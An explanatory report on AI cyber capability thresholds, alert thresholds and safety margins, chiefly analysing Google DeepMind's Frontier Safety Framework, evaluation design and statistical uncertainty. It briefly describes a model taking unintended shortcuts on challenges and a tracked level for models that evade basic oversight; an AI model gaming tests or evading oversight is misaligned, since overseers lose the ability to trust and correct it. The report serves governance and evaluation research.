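# Safety margins and alert thresholds below AI cyber capability thresholds

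## Cyber capability thresholds and why a warning level sits below them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, documents in which they promise stronger safeguards once a model becomes able to contribute to severe harm. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's framework requires those safeguards. In cybersecurity, this means the ability to help people attack computer systems or to attack them without human help. Some developers also set a warning level below the threshold, so that they know a model is getting close before it gets there. The distance between the warning level and the threshold is the safety margin.

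The idea of such policies came from METR, a nonprofit group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the group introduced the idea in 2023 and a developer piloted the first policy that September. Google DeepMind released the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, with a plan for tests that would leave a "safety buffer" below each threshold. METR also records that sixteen companies agreed to adopt such policies at the AI Seoul Summit that month.

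### Thresholds and uplift

A developer could base a threshold on training compute, risk, or capability. Training compute is easy to measure, but more of it does not always make a model more dangerous. Risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, matters most, but nobody can estimate it reliably. Capability is easier to assess than risk and more closely tied to danger than compute is. Most developers chose it for cyber risks for this reason, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry's own association.

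Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, its staff identify the main paths by which a model could lead to severe damage, then define the CCL as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. Staff split each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to the final damage, and went through each case with one or two specialists to estimate what each phase had cost the attacker and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The resulting threshold is qualitative. A model reaches it when it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe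 scale".

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with a model than without it. Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI, while Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. A model that only matched a rival's public model could therefore give large uplift by Google DeepMind's baseline but very little by Amazon's, if Amazon's baseline includes the rival's model.

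*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of uplift. A model may raise people's skill, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, or it may raise throughput, so that skilled attackers can strike faster and at more targets. Both reduce the time, labour and expertise an attack requires. Finding a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, can take specialists months. A model that did much of that work would remove one of the barriers that keep attacks using these flaws rare.

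The thresholds that developers had published by January 2026 mostly describe either a model that lets people with limited training carry out sophisticated attacks or one that completes an attack from start to finish by itself. Many also contain a word such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves what it means. Developers also haven't settled whether a little help to thousands of novices should count the same as a great deal of help to one attacker.

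### How developers test for it

The most direct test of uplift is a controlled trial. One group attempts security tasks with the model, another uses a search engine and ordinary tools, and the researchers compare the results. These trials need human participants, so developers rely on tests they can automate. Quizzes on security knowledge are the easiest to run, but a model can correctly explain how an attack works and still be unable to perform it.

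Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in an isolated computer system, and the model has to retrieve it, typically by finding and exploiting a weakness. The model needs a scaffold, software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Google DeepMind's scaffold prompts the model to make and revise plans, and lets it run system commands, write and execute Python programs, and search the web.

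Rodriguez and colleagues based the company's main set of challenges on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. They distilled these into seven typical attack patterns, looked for the stages where attackers usually get stuck, and commissioned 50 new challenges around those stages. Because the challenges were new, a model could not have learned the answers from public write-ups during training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 12 of the 50 challenges but none of the 12 hard ones.

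Evaluators have to choose what counts as solving a challenge. Google DeepMind gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt. It has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, and about a 98 per cent chance in 200. This generous rule makes sense for a danger test because an attacker can also try again, but it means the model may nearly always fail a challenge listed as "solved".

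An end-to-end challenge, by contrast, simulates a whole attack. The model must, for instance, scout a network, break into one machine, map what lies behind it and break into a second. If it fails at any stage, it fails the challenge. If the stages were independent, a model that succeeded at each of these four 70 per cent of the time would complete the attack in only about a quarter of its attempts. The same model can therefore score very differently on the two kinds of test. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard capture-the-flag challenges but none of 13 end-to-end ones.

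### Why one test cannot settle the matter

Even if a model falls clearly short of the threshold on the day of the test, three things can go wrong, and a safety margin has to leave room for each.

Developers keep training a model after they release it, and they do not repeat the full set of tests for every version. Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before a new model's first release and repeats it only for later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance. METR's undated template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, written for developers that trail the leading companies, calls for a full assessment at least every six months. Between evaluations, a model's ability can pass the threshold without anyone having measured it. Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that learns only afterwards that its model has reached a threshold may have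 to stop a release while it builds them. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, therefore promised tests frequent enough to give notice before a model reaches a threshold.

The second difficulty is that users may get more out of a model than the testers did, because few tests before a release can match what thousands of users try in the months after it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, better tools, a larger computing budget or further training. A failed challenge shows only that the model failed with a particular scaffold and amount of effort. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version now in force, states that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk, and concludes that the tests must be conservative. METR's template says that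 before testers conclude that a model cannot do a task, they should have tried as hard as a malicious actor who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) and could retrain it on harmful tasks or run several copies as a team.

The tests themselves can also err in either direction. Public capture-the-flag challenges may overstate a model's ability if their solutions were in its training data. Simulated networks usually have no defenders, which also makes attacks look easier than they are. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected evading detection and keeping access to a compromised system, so a model that is especially good at hiding could score too low. Some cases are harder to classify. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, using an unintended shortcut on two of them. Google DeepMind's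 specialists read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have succeeded the intended way too, and counted both.

Underestimating a model's cyber capability is worse than overestimating it, because a dangerous model then goes into general use without the safeguards it needs. An overestimate makes the developer add safeguards early, at some expense and with some irritation to legitimate security researchers. A safety margin exists to guard against underestimates, which are also harder to notice because a list of failed challenges doesn't show how close the model came to passing.

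### Three devices that are easy to confuse

Developers have more than one way of acting before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold, and the vocabulary overlaps badly.

Google DeepMind uses "alert threshold" to mean a warning level below a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model that crosses it may reach the CCL before the next full assessment, so the company responds with a plan, usually to prepare or apply safeguards.

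A lower threshold for lesser harm is meant to address a smaller danger that is already present, not to warn of a larger one. Google DeepMind introduced one, called the Tracked Capability Level, in April 2026 for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm, and attached proportionate safeguards to it. It has set such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not for cyber attacks. Microsoft does have graded levels for cyber, including a "medium" level for models that help low-skilled people with phishing and similar small-scale work. Reaching a lower level can still give useful notice that a higher one is coming, which is probably why people mistake lower levels for alert thresholds.

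A developer can also build caution into its verdict without adding a new level. If the evidence does not show that a model is below the capability threshold, the developer treats the model as having reached it. Google DeepMind calls this verdict "cannot rule out". It initially reached this verdict on the weapons threshold for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a 2025 model, but concluded after further analysis that the model was below the threshold. Under a stricter version of the rule in METR's template, a developer that cannot rule out a key capability must put the corresponding safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can.

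Suppose a hypothetical model, Heron, scores 70 on a single test of cyber ability marked from 0 to 100. The capability threshold for severe harm is 80, the alert threshold is 65, and a separate threshold for lesser harm is 50. No real developer has a scale this simple, and experts weigh several kinds of evidence before they decide.

Heron has passed the lesser-harm threshold, so it is already capable of that smaller harm, and the safeguards for it apply at once. It has also passed the alert threshold, which means it is close enough to 80 that its next version might get there before anyone runs the full test again, so the developer draws up a response plan. Neither result implies that Heron can contribute to severe harm today. To judge that, the developer has to estimate how far the score might understate Heron's ability. If weak elicitation and test errors could together be hiding 12 points,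 Heron's real ability might be 82. The developer then cannot rule out that Heron has reached the severe-harm threshold, so the full safeguards for severe harm apply.

If the testers do more work and become confident that the score is at most 6 points too low, they can put Heron's real ability at 76 at most, and the "cannot rule out" verdict no longer applies. The alert remains in force because testing this version more carefully does not delay the next one. The safeguards against lesser harm also remain in place.

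Google DeepMind's terms make the distinction harder to follow. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro uses "safety margin" for the allowance for uncertainty in the verdict, while its frameworks use "safety buffer" for the distance between the alert threshold and the CCL. The two depend on each other. Heron's developer left 15 points between the alert and the threshold, perhaps because it expected a new version to gain about that much between evaluation rounds. If the test understates ability by 12 points, a model that scores 65, just enough to set off the alert, has a real ability of 77, which leaves only three points for the growth that the 15 were meant to cover.

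## How Google DeepMind's alert threshold works

Google DeepMind sets the rules for its alert threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has published in four versions: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026). Version 3.1 applies to frontier models, which Google defines as those whose general abilities come near or exceed those of its other models.

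### What triggers a full assessment

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The central evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which test how close the model's dangerous capabilities are to a threshold. Google can skip the assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the people responsible judge that the release would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a CCL.

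Versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. A later version can therefore be much better at security work than the one Google tested without counting as a new model. Google fully assesses a later version only if it is materially better and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

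Version 3.0 contained only the condition about improvement. Google DeepMind promised to reassess any materially better version, explaining that the improvement might have undermined the earlier verdict. In version 3.1 that explanation became a separate condition, which gives staff more room to decide that a stronger version needs no new assessment. The glossary's example of an improvement serious enough to matter is a version that reaches a CCL its predecessor had not reached, which staff can hardly know without doing the assessment.

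Staff use a lighter check, the "material capability change assessment", to decide whether the conditions hold. They usually run it on several saved versions of a model at the end of a round of post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. They consider each version's origin, size, input and output types, and general benchmark scores. They may also run reduced forms of the early warning evaluations to confirm that it remains below the CCL. These evaluations are optional, so a version can pass on general benchmarks without taking any cyber test. Because the comparison is with the CCL, a version that had crossed the lower alert threshold since the last full assessment could also pass.

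Google often clears a model by citing its assessment of a stronger one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on results for Gemini 3 Pro because Flash is less capable. Google DeepMind (2026) reasoned similarly in August about three Gemini 3.5 audio models that translate and transcribe speech, citing its assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This is sensible as long as dangerous ability rises with general ability, and a transcription model is unlikely to be the company's best at hacking. The reasoning is weaker for a model trained specifically for security work, which might find flaws better than a generally stronger model. Google has one such model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the subject of Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026). The optional cyber tests are the important part of the lighter check for a model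 like that.

### What counts as an alert

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. The gap has to cover any improvement in the models before the next full assessment, so a marginal gap is enough only if models improve slowly or Google tests them often.

An alert threshold can be based on evidence other than test scores. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind promised a set of early warning evaluations with a specific "pass" condition, and version 2.0 named that condition the "alert threshold". For the CCLs on AI research, version 3.0 allowed the company to use evidence of its own research progress instead of scores. Version 3.1 allowed evidence other than scores for every CCL, so the cyber alert may now depend on evaluation results, expert assessments and "other sources of information".

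Expert judgement can correct for a bad test, as it did when Gemini 3 Pro solved challenges through a shortcut. But outsiders can't check a judgement the way they can check a score against a published pass mark. None of the four versions gives a figure for the cyber alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below the CCL it is, whether Google held successive models to the same standard, or whether the threshold has moved.

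### What happens when a model crosses it

Once a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL and analyse the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed". They then draw up a response plan to prepare for future models that reach the CCL.

Most response plans consist mainly of safeguards, some of which protect the model's weights from theft or tampering. For models that reach the cyber CCL, Google recommends Security Level 2+, which is based on the second level of a scale from the research institute RAND. It adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminal groups, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. Google acknowledges that governments might also want to steal such a model, but argues that stricter security would sacrifice too much innovation, since defenders could use automation too and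 society would adapt. Other safeguards limit what users can do with a released model. Google can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use, suspend accounts, verify users' identities, and pay outsiders who report ways around the protections.

Google doesn't have to finish any of this before a release. If the assessment finds that a model has reached no CCL, the company deems its risk acceptable, even if the model has crossed an alert threshold. Once a model reaches a CCL, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and Google may release the model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case. In making that decision, Google may conclude that its release adds little risk if another company's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

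Version 3.1 also allows Google to move the alert threshold. If a model reaches the threshold but Google judges that the model's risk remains acceptable and its abilities are still far from the CCL, Google may respond by "updating the alert threshold" to keep the margin the right size. Here, updating the threshold can only sensibly mean raising it, because Google has decided that the alert came too early.

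There can be a good reason for this, because the cyber CCL is a description in words and its position on any test is an estimate. Heron, the hypothetical model, scored 70 on a test with an alert threshold of 65 and a capability threshold of 80. Specialists might study its attempts and conclude that real attacks are harder than the test implied, so the capability threshold belongs at 90. Google could then raise the alert threshold to 75 and keep the 15-point margin. But if the specialists leave the capability threshold at 80 and raise the alert threshold to 75 because Heron itself seems harmless, the margin falls to five points, and the next model has less room to improve before it becomes dangerous. The clause permits either change, and the framework doesn't require Google to publish which one it made. Google commits to disclosure only when a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated,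 material risk to public safety, in which case it "aims" to inform the authorities.

Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model crossed the alert threshold while still far from the CCL, the company's response plan could add further assessments to show when stronger safeguards became necessary. The threshold itself stayed the same. Version 3.1 replaced this provision with one that lets the company update the threshold.

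Under a separate clause, in the framework since version 2.0, Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds if models improve so fast that the margin looks too small. Suppose models had been gaining 15 points on Heron's test between rounds and now gain 25. Google DeepMind could lower the alert from 65 to 55. It could also test twice as often, so that models gained about 12.5 points between rounds, which the old margin would cover. But more frequent tests would help less with getting safeguards ready in time, because a model just below the old alert could still gain 15 points in about 60% of the time it took before, while new safeguards would take just as long to build.

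This clause also permits Google to act without committing it to do so. Google doesn't define what rate of progress would make the margin inadequate, how it measures that rate, or how soon it would have to act.

It is also unclear who would make the decision. Version 2.0 named three bodies that might review and approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.0 does not name them. Version 3.1 adds a one-paragraph governance section, which states that Google has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. It does not specify who approves the response plan or a change to the alert threshold.

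### How the rules changed from 2024 to 2026

Only version 1.0 stated how often Google meant to test its models. Google aimed to evaluate them for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and for the size of the model and its training data. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

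A footnote tied the margin to this interval. Google DeepMind would design tests that it was confident a model would pass, triggering the alert, before the model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. For example, if a model would reach the CCL at 60 units of effective compute, the alert has to trigger by 10 units. A model that hasn't triggered it must be below 10 units, so it will still be below 60 after a sixfold increase, when the next test is due.

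Under this arrangement, the timing of tests depended on how fast Google scaled up its training, not on the calendar. But it required Google to know how test results would relate to effective compute for models it hadn't built yet, which is hard to predict with confidence. It also treated the two kinds of progress somewhat separately. A model with a fivefold increase in effective compute and ten weeks of fine-tuning would not have completed either interval, yet its total gain might exceed what either one allowed for.

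By February 2025 the company had removed the figures and said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly". The cyber CCL also changed over the same period.

| Version | When Google tests again | Cyber CCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Aims for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | A model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, or can enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks |
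| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly", and when a model might show an exceptional increase in ability | A model can drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, or can cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks at least tenfold |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Before a new model's first external release, and for later versions that are materially better | A model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
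| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, but for later versions only if the improvement could also undermine the case that the risk is acceptable | Same wording as 3.0 |

In 2024 the CCLs described what a model could do and for whom. Version 2.0 redefined one of them as a tenfold reduction in an attacker's costs compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 removed that number and the separate CCL for automated attacks, and used expected harm as the criterion instead. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warranted the most rigorous treatment.

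It is unclear whether version 3.0 raised or lowered the bar for cyber overall. It raised the bar by requiring harm at severe scale, which an attack on a poorly defended small company would rarely cause. But Google now measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which lowers the bar because a model gives more uplift by that standard than by comparison with the AI of 2024. These changes can move the CCL even if the test and the models stay the same. If the alert threshold also stays the same, a higher CCL widens the safety margin and a lower one narrows it. Google hasn't published the position of the CCL or the alert threshold, so nobody outside the company can work out which happened.

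Google also removed the hold it had tied to the alert threshold. In version 1.0, Google said that if a model reached the threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take additional measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a CCL unprotected. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" such a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no hold tied to the threshold, although Google still requires approval before it releases a model that has reached a CCL.

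### Tracked Capability Levels, and their absence in cyber

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to help Google "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", according to an April 2026 update by Flynn and colleagues.

Google has defined two TCLs. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. The other concerns misalignment, the danger that a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 used almost the same words for the lower of two experimental CCLs on misalignment. The level was only illustrative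 in version 3.0. Version 3.1 gave it a lower rank but added regular risk assessments.

There is no TCL for cyber. Google wrote in April that it might add levels for other risks as its analysis of threats developed, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, still contains TCL assessments only for the weapons domain and loss of control, and only a CCL assessment for cyber.

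Before Google releases a model that has reached the weapons TCL, its governance function has to find the remaining risk acceptable. A model that has crossed the cyber alert threshold needs a response plan but not this approval, because Google has set no formal cyber level between harmless and severe. A model could therefore make ordinary fraud or small-scale extortion much easier without reaching any level in the framework that requires approval.

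### The inference behind the safety buffer

The clearest statement of what an alert threshold is supposed to achieve appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). If a frontier model does not reach the alert threshold for a CCL, the company writes, it can assume that models developed before the next regular testing interval will not reach that CCL. The conclusion follows if four things are true:

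1. The assessment is accurate enough that a model which appears to be below the alert threshold really is below it.
2. The tested model is at least as capable in cyber as any other model Google has at the time.
3. Google carries out the next full assessment on schedule.
4. No model developed before then exceeds the tested model's ability by more than the distance between the alert threshold and the CCL.

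Let *a* be the tested model's ability, *A* the alert threshold, *C* the CCL and *g* the largest gain before the next assessment. If *a* < *A* and *g* ≤ *C* − *A*, then *a* + *g* < *C*. With Heron's figures, a model whose real ability is 64 can gain 15 points and stay just below 80. If it gains 20, it reaches 84 without any warning.

So the inference requires an upper bound on progress between rounds rather than an average. If models usually gain eight points between rounds but occasionally gain 20, a 15-point margin is usually more than enough, but it is too small for the large gains that Google needs it to cover.

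Google hasn't stated a maximum for how much cyber ability a model can gain between assessments, either in the model card or in any version of the framework. Version 1.0 came closest, because it fixed how much training could happen between assessments. The model card refers to tests "at a fixed cadence", but the framework in force at the time gave no interval, and version 3.1 doesn't give one either.

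For more explanation, the card refers readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on the company's safety strategy. One of the paper's core assumptions is "approximate continuity", the expectation that ordinary scaling will not produce a large, sudden jump in general AI capability. This is the closest thing to a bound on progress, but a fixed testing schedule requires a bound on progress over time. The paper defines continuity relative to computation, research effort and data, and expressly not relative to time. If a company triples its computing power within a few months, its models can improve smoothly relative to computation and still improve very quickly. The assumption therefore suits Version 1.0's testing interval, which counted progress mostly in effective compute, but not a schedule set in months.

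Google also tests when it detects a significant jump in capability, and under version 3.1 it fully assesses every new frontier model before the model's first general release. These tests should reveal a sudden leap in a new model before the public can use it, even if the previous model showed no sign of a leap. This makes the missing bound less dangerous, but Google still needs one because it relies on the lighter check to detect jumps in later versions, and that check may consist only of general benchmarks. A leap found just before release also leaves no time to prepare safeguards, and the early alert was meant to provide that time.

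*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) raises a more basic objection to safety buffers. Developers who use them look for precursor abilities, weaker skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The paper calls the assumptions behind this approach unjustifiable, because the dangerous ability may follow the precursor sooner than expected, or arrive without it and so without warning. In cyber, a developer might plausibly expect models to solve most isolated hacking challenges well before they can carry out a complete attack, but still have little idea how long the gap will last. The paper accepts that thorough evaluations could detect dangerous abilities that appear suddenly and are open to misuse by people, but it objects to using today's results to predict what the next model will be able to do.

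By the time Google published the card, it could no longer use the inference for cyber, because the inference applies only to models below the alert threshold and earlier Gemini models had already crossed the cyber alert threshold. Google therefore tested Gemini 3.1 Pro further and concluded directly that it was below the CCL. That conclusion gives no assurance about the next model. Once models have passed the alert threshold, version 3.1 provides no second warning level before the CCL unless Google raises the threshold or sets another.

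### Praise and criticism from outside

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, considered version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall. The reviewer praised the TCLs for bringing in risk management before harm becomes severe, though that benefit doesn't yet extend to cyber. The reviewer also welcomed the higher security standard and the clearer account of when Google reassesses a new version.

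The reviewer's main complaint is that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The framework provides for consulting external experts "as needed" but doesn't specify when, what information they would get or what role they would have. Anthropic, by comparison, has committed to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The reviewer also finds the governance section thin because it doesn't identify who can block a release or explain what happens when internal teams disagree.

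These criticisms apply especially to the alert threshold because so much of the procedure is left to Google's discretion. Google decides whether a new version needs a full assessment, whether a model has crossed the threshold, how far it is from the CCL, and whether the threshold should move. The GovAI review doesn't discuss the lack of a published figure for the threshold. A figure alone would still leave much to Google's judgment, since Google also weighs expert opinion, but publishing the figure and any later changes to it would let outsiders see whether the margin had narrowed.

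## How to calculate the width of a safety margin

Google DeepMind's safety margin has to exceed the capability models gain between evaluation rounds, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent assessment, notes that the company never describes its "safety buffer". According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, developers usually set a buffer as an amount of effective compute or a number of months, then look for a test result that shows a model is still that far from the threshold. The paper does not specify how many months.

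### A simple formula

The test for Heron, the hypothetical model, was scored in points, so its safety margin was a difference of 15 points. If capability grows exponentially, the margin has to be a ratio instead, because capability that doubles every few months increases by more in each period than in the one before.

A suitable measure for calculating the width of a safety margin is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, uses a time horizon for its cyber threshold, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, offensive security challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double.

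Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold today. Nothing happens until the next full test, *D* months from now. If a newer version sets off the alert then, the developer starts to build safeguards, which takes another *L* months. Throughout these *D* + *L* months, every version has to stay below the capability threshold. With a doubling time of *T* months, the time horizon grows over that period by a factor of 2^((*D* + *L*)/*T*), so the alert threshold has to be lower than the capability threshold by at least that factor. Two more factors lower it further: *E* allows for what users may later get out of a model, and *U* for errors in the test. If *C* is the capability threshold and *A* the alert threshold, then:

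A = C / (2^((D + L)/T) × E × U)

The formula is an illustration and does not come from Google or any other developer. METR's draft calls for margins that cover much the same things (improvements after the test and weak elicitation during it), plus the chance that safeguards fail. The formula omits the last of these because it concerns when to start building safeguards, not how well they work.

The growth term accounts for future versions of the model, which the developer can delay or cancel, while *E* accounts for users making the already released model more capable with better prompts and tools. If all training stopped, the growth term would fall to 1 but *E* would not change.

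*T* and *E* can overlap. If a developer estimates *T* by testing each new model with the best scaffold available at the time, some of the growth it measures comes from better scaffolds, and *E* includes part of that improvement again. This makes the margin somewhat too wide for future versions, which is safer than making it too narrow.

### A worked example

Take a capability threshold at tasks of 40 hours, about a working week. The developer tests every six months and sets both *E* and *U* at 1.5. These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic, not measurements. Together, *E* and *U* divide the threshold by 2.25, so the alert would belong at 17.8 hours even if models never improved. Growth lowers it further:

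| Doubling time (*T*) | Time to build safeguards (*L*) | Growth to allow for | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 0 | 1.68 times | 10.6 hours |
| 5 months | 0 | 2.30 times | 7.7 hours |
| 5 months | 3 months | 3.48 times | 5.1 hours |

Setting *L* to zero makes sense if the safeguards already exist, or if the developer is willing to hold back a finished model while it builds them. A developer that wants to release on schedule has to count the building time, which is three months in this example and lowers the alert threshold by another third. Testing every three months instead of every six would bring *D* + *L* back to six months and the alert threshold back to 7.7 hours.

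Overestimating the doubling time *T* makes the safety margin too narrow. Suppose the developer assumes eight months and sets the alert at 10.6 hours, but the true doubling time is five months. If *E* and *U* are at their full values, a model measured just under the alert could actually be at 23.8 hours. Six months later, its successor could be at about 55 hours, well past the threshold, without any alert in between.

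A wide margin can also make a developer start work on safeguards too early. If the test turns out to be accurate and users can add nothing, an alert at 5.1 hours comes almost 15 months before models reach 40 hours, and the developer would have started about a year earlier than it needed to. How wasteful this is depends on what the alert requires. Google's framework requires only a response plan, which is much less burdensome than restricting a product that people already use.

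### When progress comes in jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but a developer's best model usually improves in steps, when a new training run finishes or a new method works. Suppose the time horizon grows by 0.75 doublings in four rounds out of five, and by three doublings in the fifth. The average is 1.2 doublings per round, the same as a five-month doubling time gives over six months. A developer looking only at the average would put the alert at 7.7 hours. But a jump of three doublings would multiply the time horizon of a model just under the alert by eight, to about 62 hours, even with a perfect test and no later gains from users.

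The remedy is to replace the average with a high percentile of growth, an amount that growth seldom exceeds. In this example the 90th percentile is three doublings, which puts the alert at 2.2 hours instead of 7.7. The percentile determines how often growth will exceed the allowance. With the 90th percentile and two rounds a year, a developer should expect this about once every five years. It does harm only if a model is close to the alert at the time and the other allowances are also used up.

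Under METR's draft, developers forecast when their models will reach the next cyber threshold, giving 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates. The 10th percentile matters most for a safety margin because it describes the case in which models reach the threshold unusually early. A developer that plans around the 50th percentile should expect its preparations to be late half the time.

### Too few tasks and too few attempts

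*U* has to cover several kinds of error, and the easiest to calculate is the error from using a small test. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, solved 0 of 13 end-to-end challenges. A model with a true solve rate of *p* on such challenges has a (1 − *p*)^13 chance of failing all 13. That chance is about 25 per cent if the true rate is 10 per cent, and it falls to 5 per cent if the true rate is about 21 per cent. A score of zero is therefore compatible, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence, with a true solve rate of up to about 21 per cent.

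This calculation assumes that the 13 challenges are a random sample of the attacks that matter, but Google commissioned them to cover seven typical attack patterns, so it is unclear exactly what larger set they represent. If several of them depend on the same skill, a model that lacks it will fail them all, and the 13 results will contain less information than 13 independent results would.

The usual shortcut for error bars, which adds about two standard errors to the observed rate, does worse. When a model fails all 13 challenges, the standard error is zero, so the shortcut puts the solve rate at exactly zero with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for small, specialised tests. It also found that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, performs poorly. Here, resampling 13 failures can only produce more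 failures, so bootstrapping would also show no uncertainty. The paper recommends exact or Bayesian methods instead. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every solve rate as equally likely gives an upper bound of about 19 per cent, close to the 21 per cent above. To bring the bound down to 5 per cent, a model would have to fail 59 challenges in a row.

If the capability threshold meant solving half of these challenges, 0 of 13 would be very strong evidence that a model was below it, because a model at that level would fail all 13 only once in 8,192 tests. The same result is much weaker evidence about whether a model is below the alert threshold. Suppose the challenges are 40-hour tasks and a model's success rate falls from 50 to 21 per cent when tasks become four times as long. A model that solves 21 per cent of the challenges then has a time horizon of 10 hours. A model that scores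 zero could therefore have a horizon of two hours or of nearly 10, so the score does not show whether it has passed either of the alert thresholds, at 5.1 and 7.7 hours.

Making too few attempts at each challenge causes a separate error. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt will leave a challenge unsolved in 10 attempts, the fewest that Google makes, about 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who can make 100 attempts would solve it more than 99 per cent of the time. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt would solve none of the 13 challenges about 27 per cent of the time if it made 10 attempts at each.

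### Tests at the wrong level

A saturated test, one that models solve nearly all of, can no longer distinguish a model that has just mastered the tasks from one that is far beyond them. Google DeepMind retired several older cyber tests because they added little to its main set of challenges, and commissioned the end-to-end challenges because it expected the main set to become inadequate soon. At first, every model scores zero on the end-to-end challenges, so the scores don't show improvements that fall short of a complete attack.

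*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends tasks at the critical level and within a certain margin below it, so that testers can follow a model's progress towards the threshold. It also recommends that experts agree on the threshold while they design the test, rather than debate it once they have the results. Partial credit would also help. A model that completes nine stages of a ten-stage attack is much closer to the threshold than one that fails at the first, but both score zero if testers count only completed attacks.

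*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how a gap between tests affects the margin. It places all tests on a single scale of danger and assumes that an AI system never passes a test above its real level, so the highest level the system demonstrates is a lower bound on its ability. How far this bound falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, *r*, which is the rate at which they detect ability at each level. If *r* is constant, the chance of failing to notice that a system has passed a given level is e^(−*rd*), where *d* is how far past that level the system has gone.

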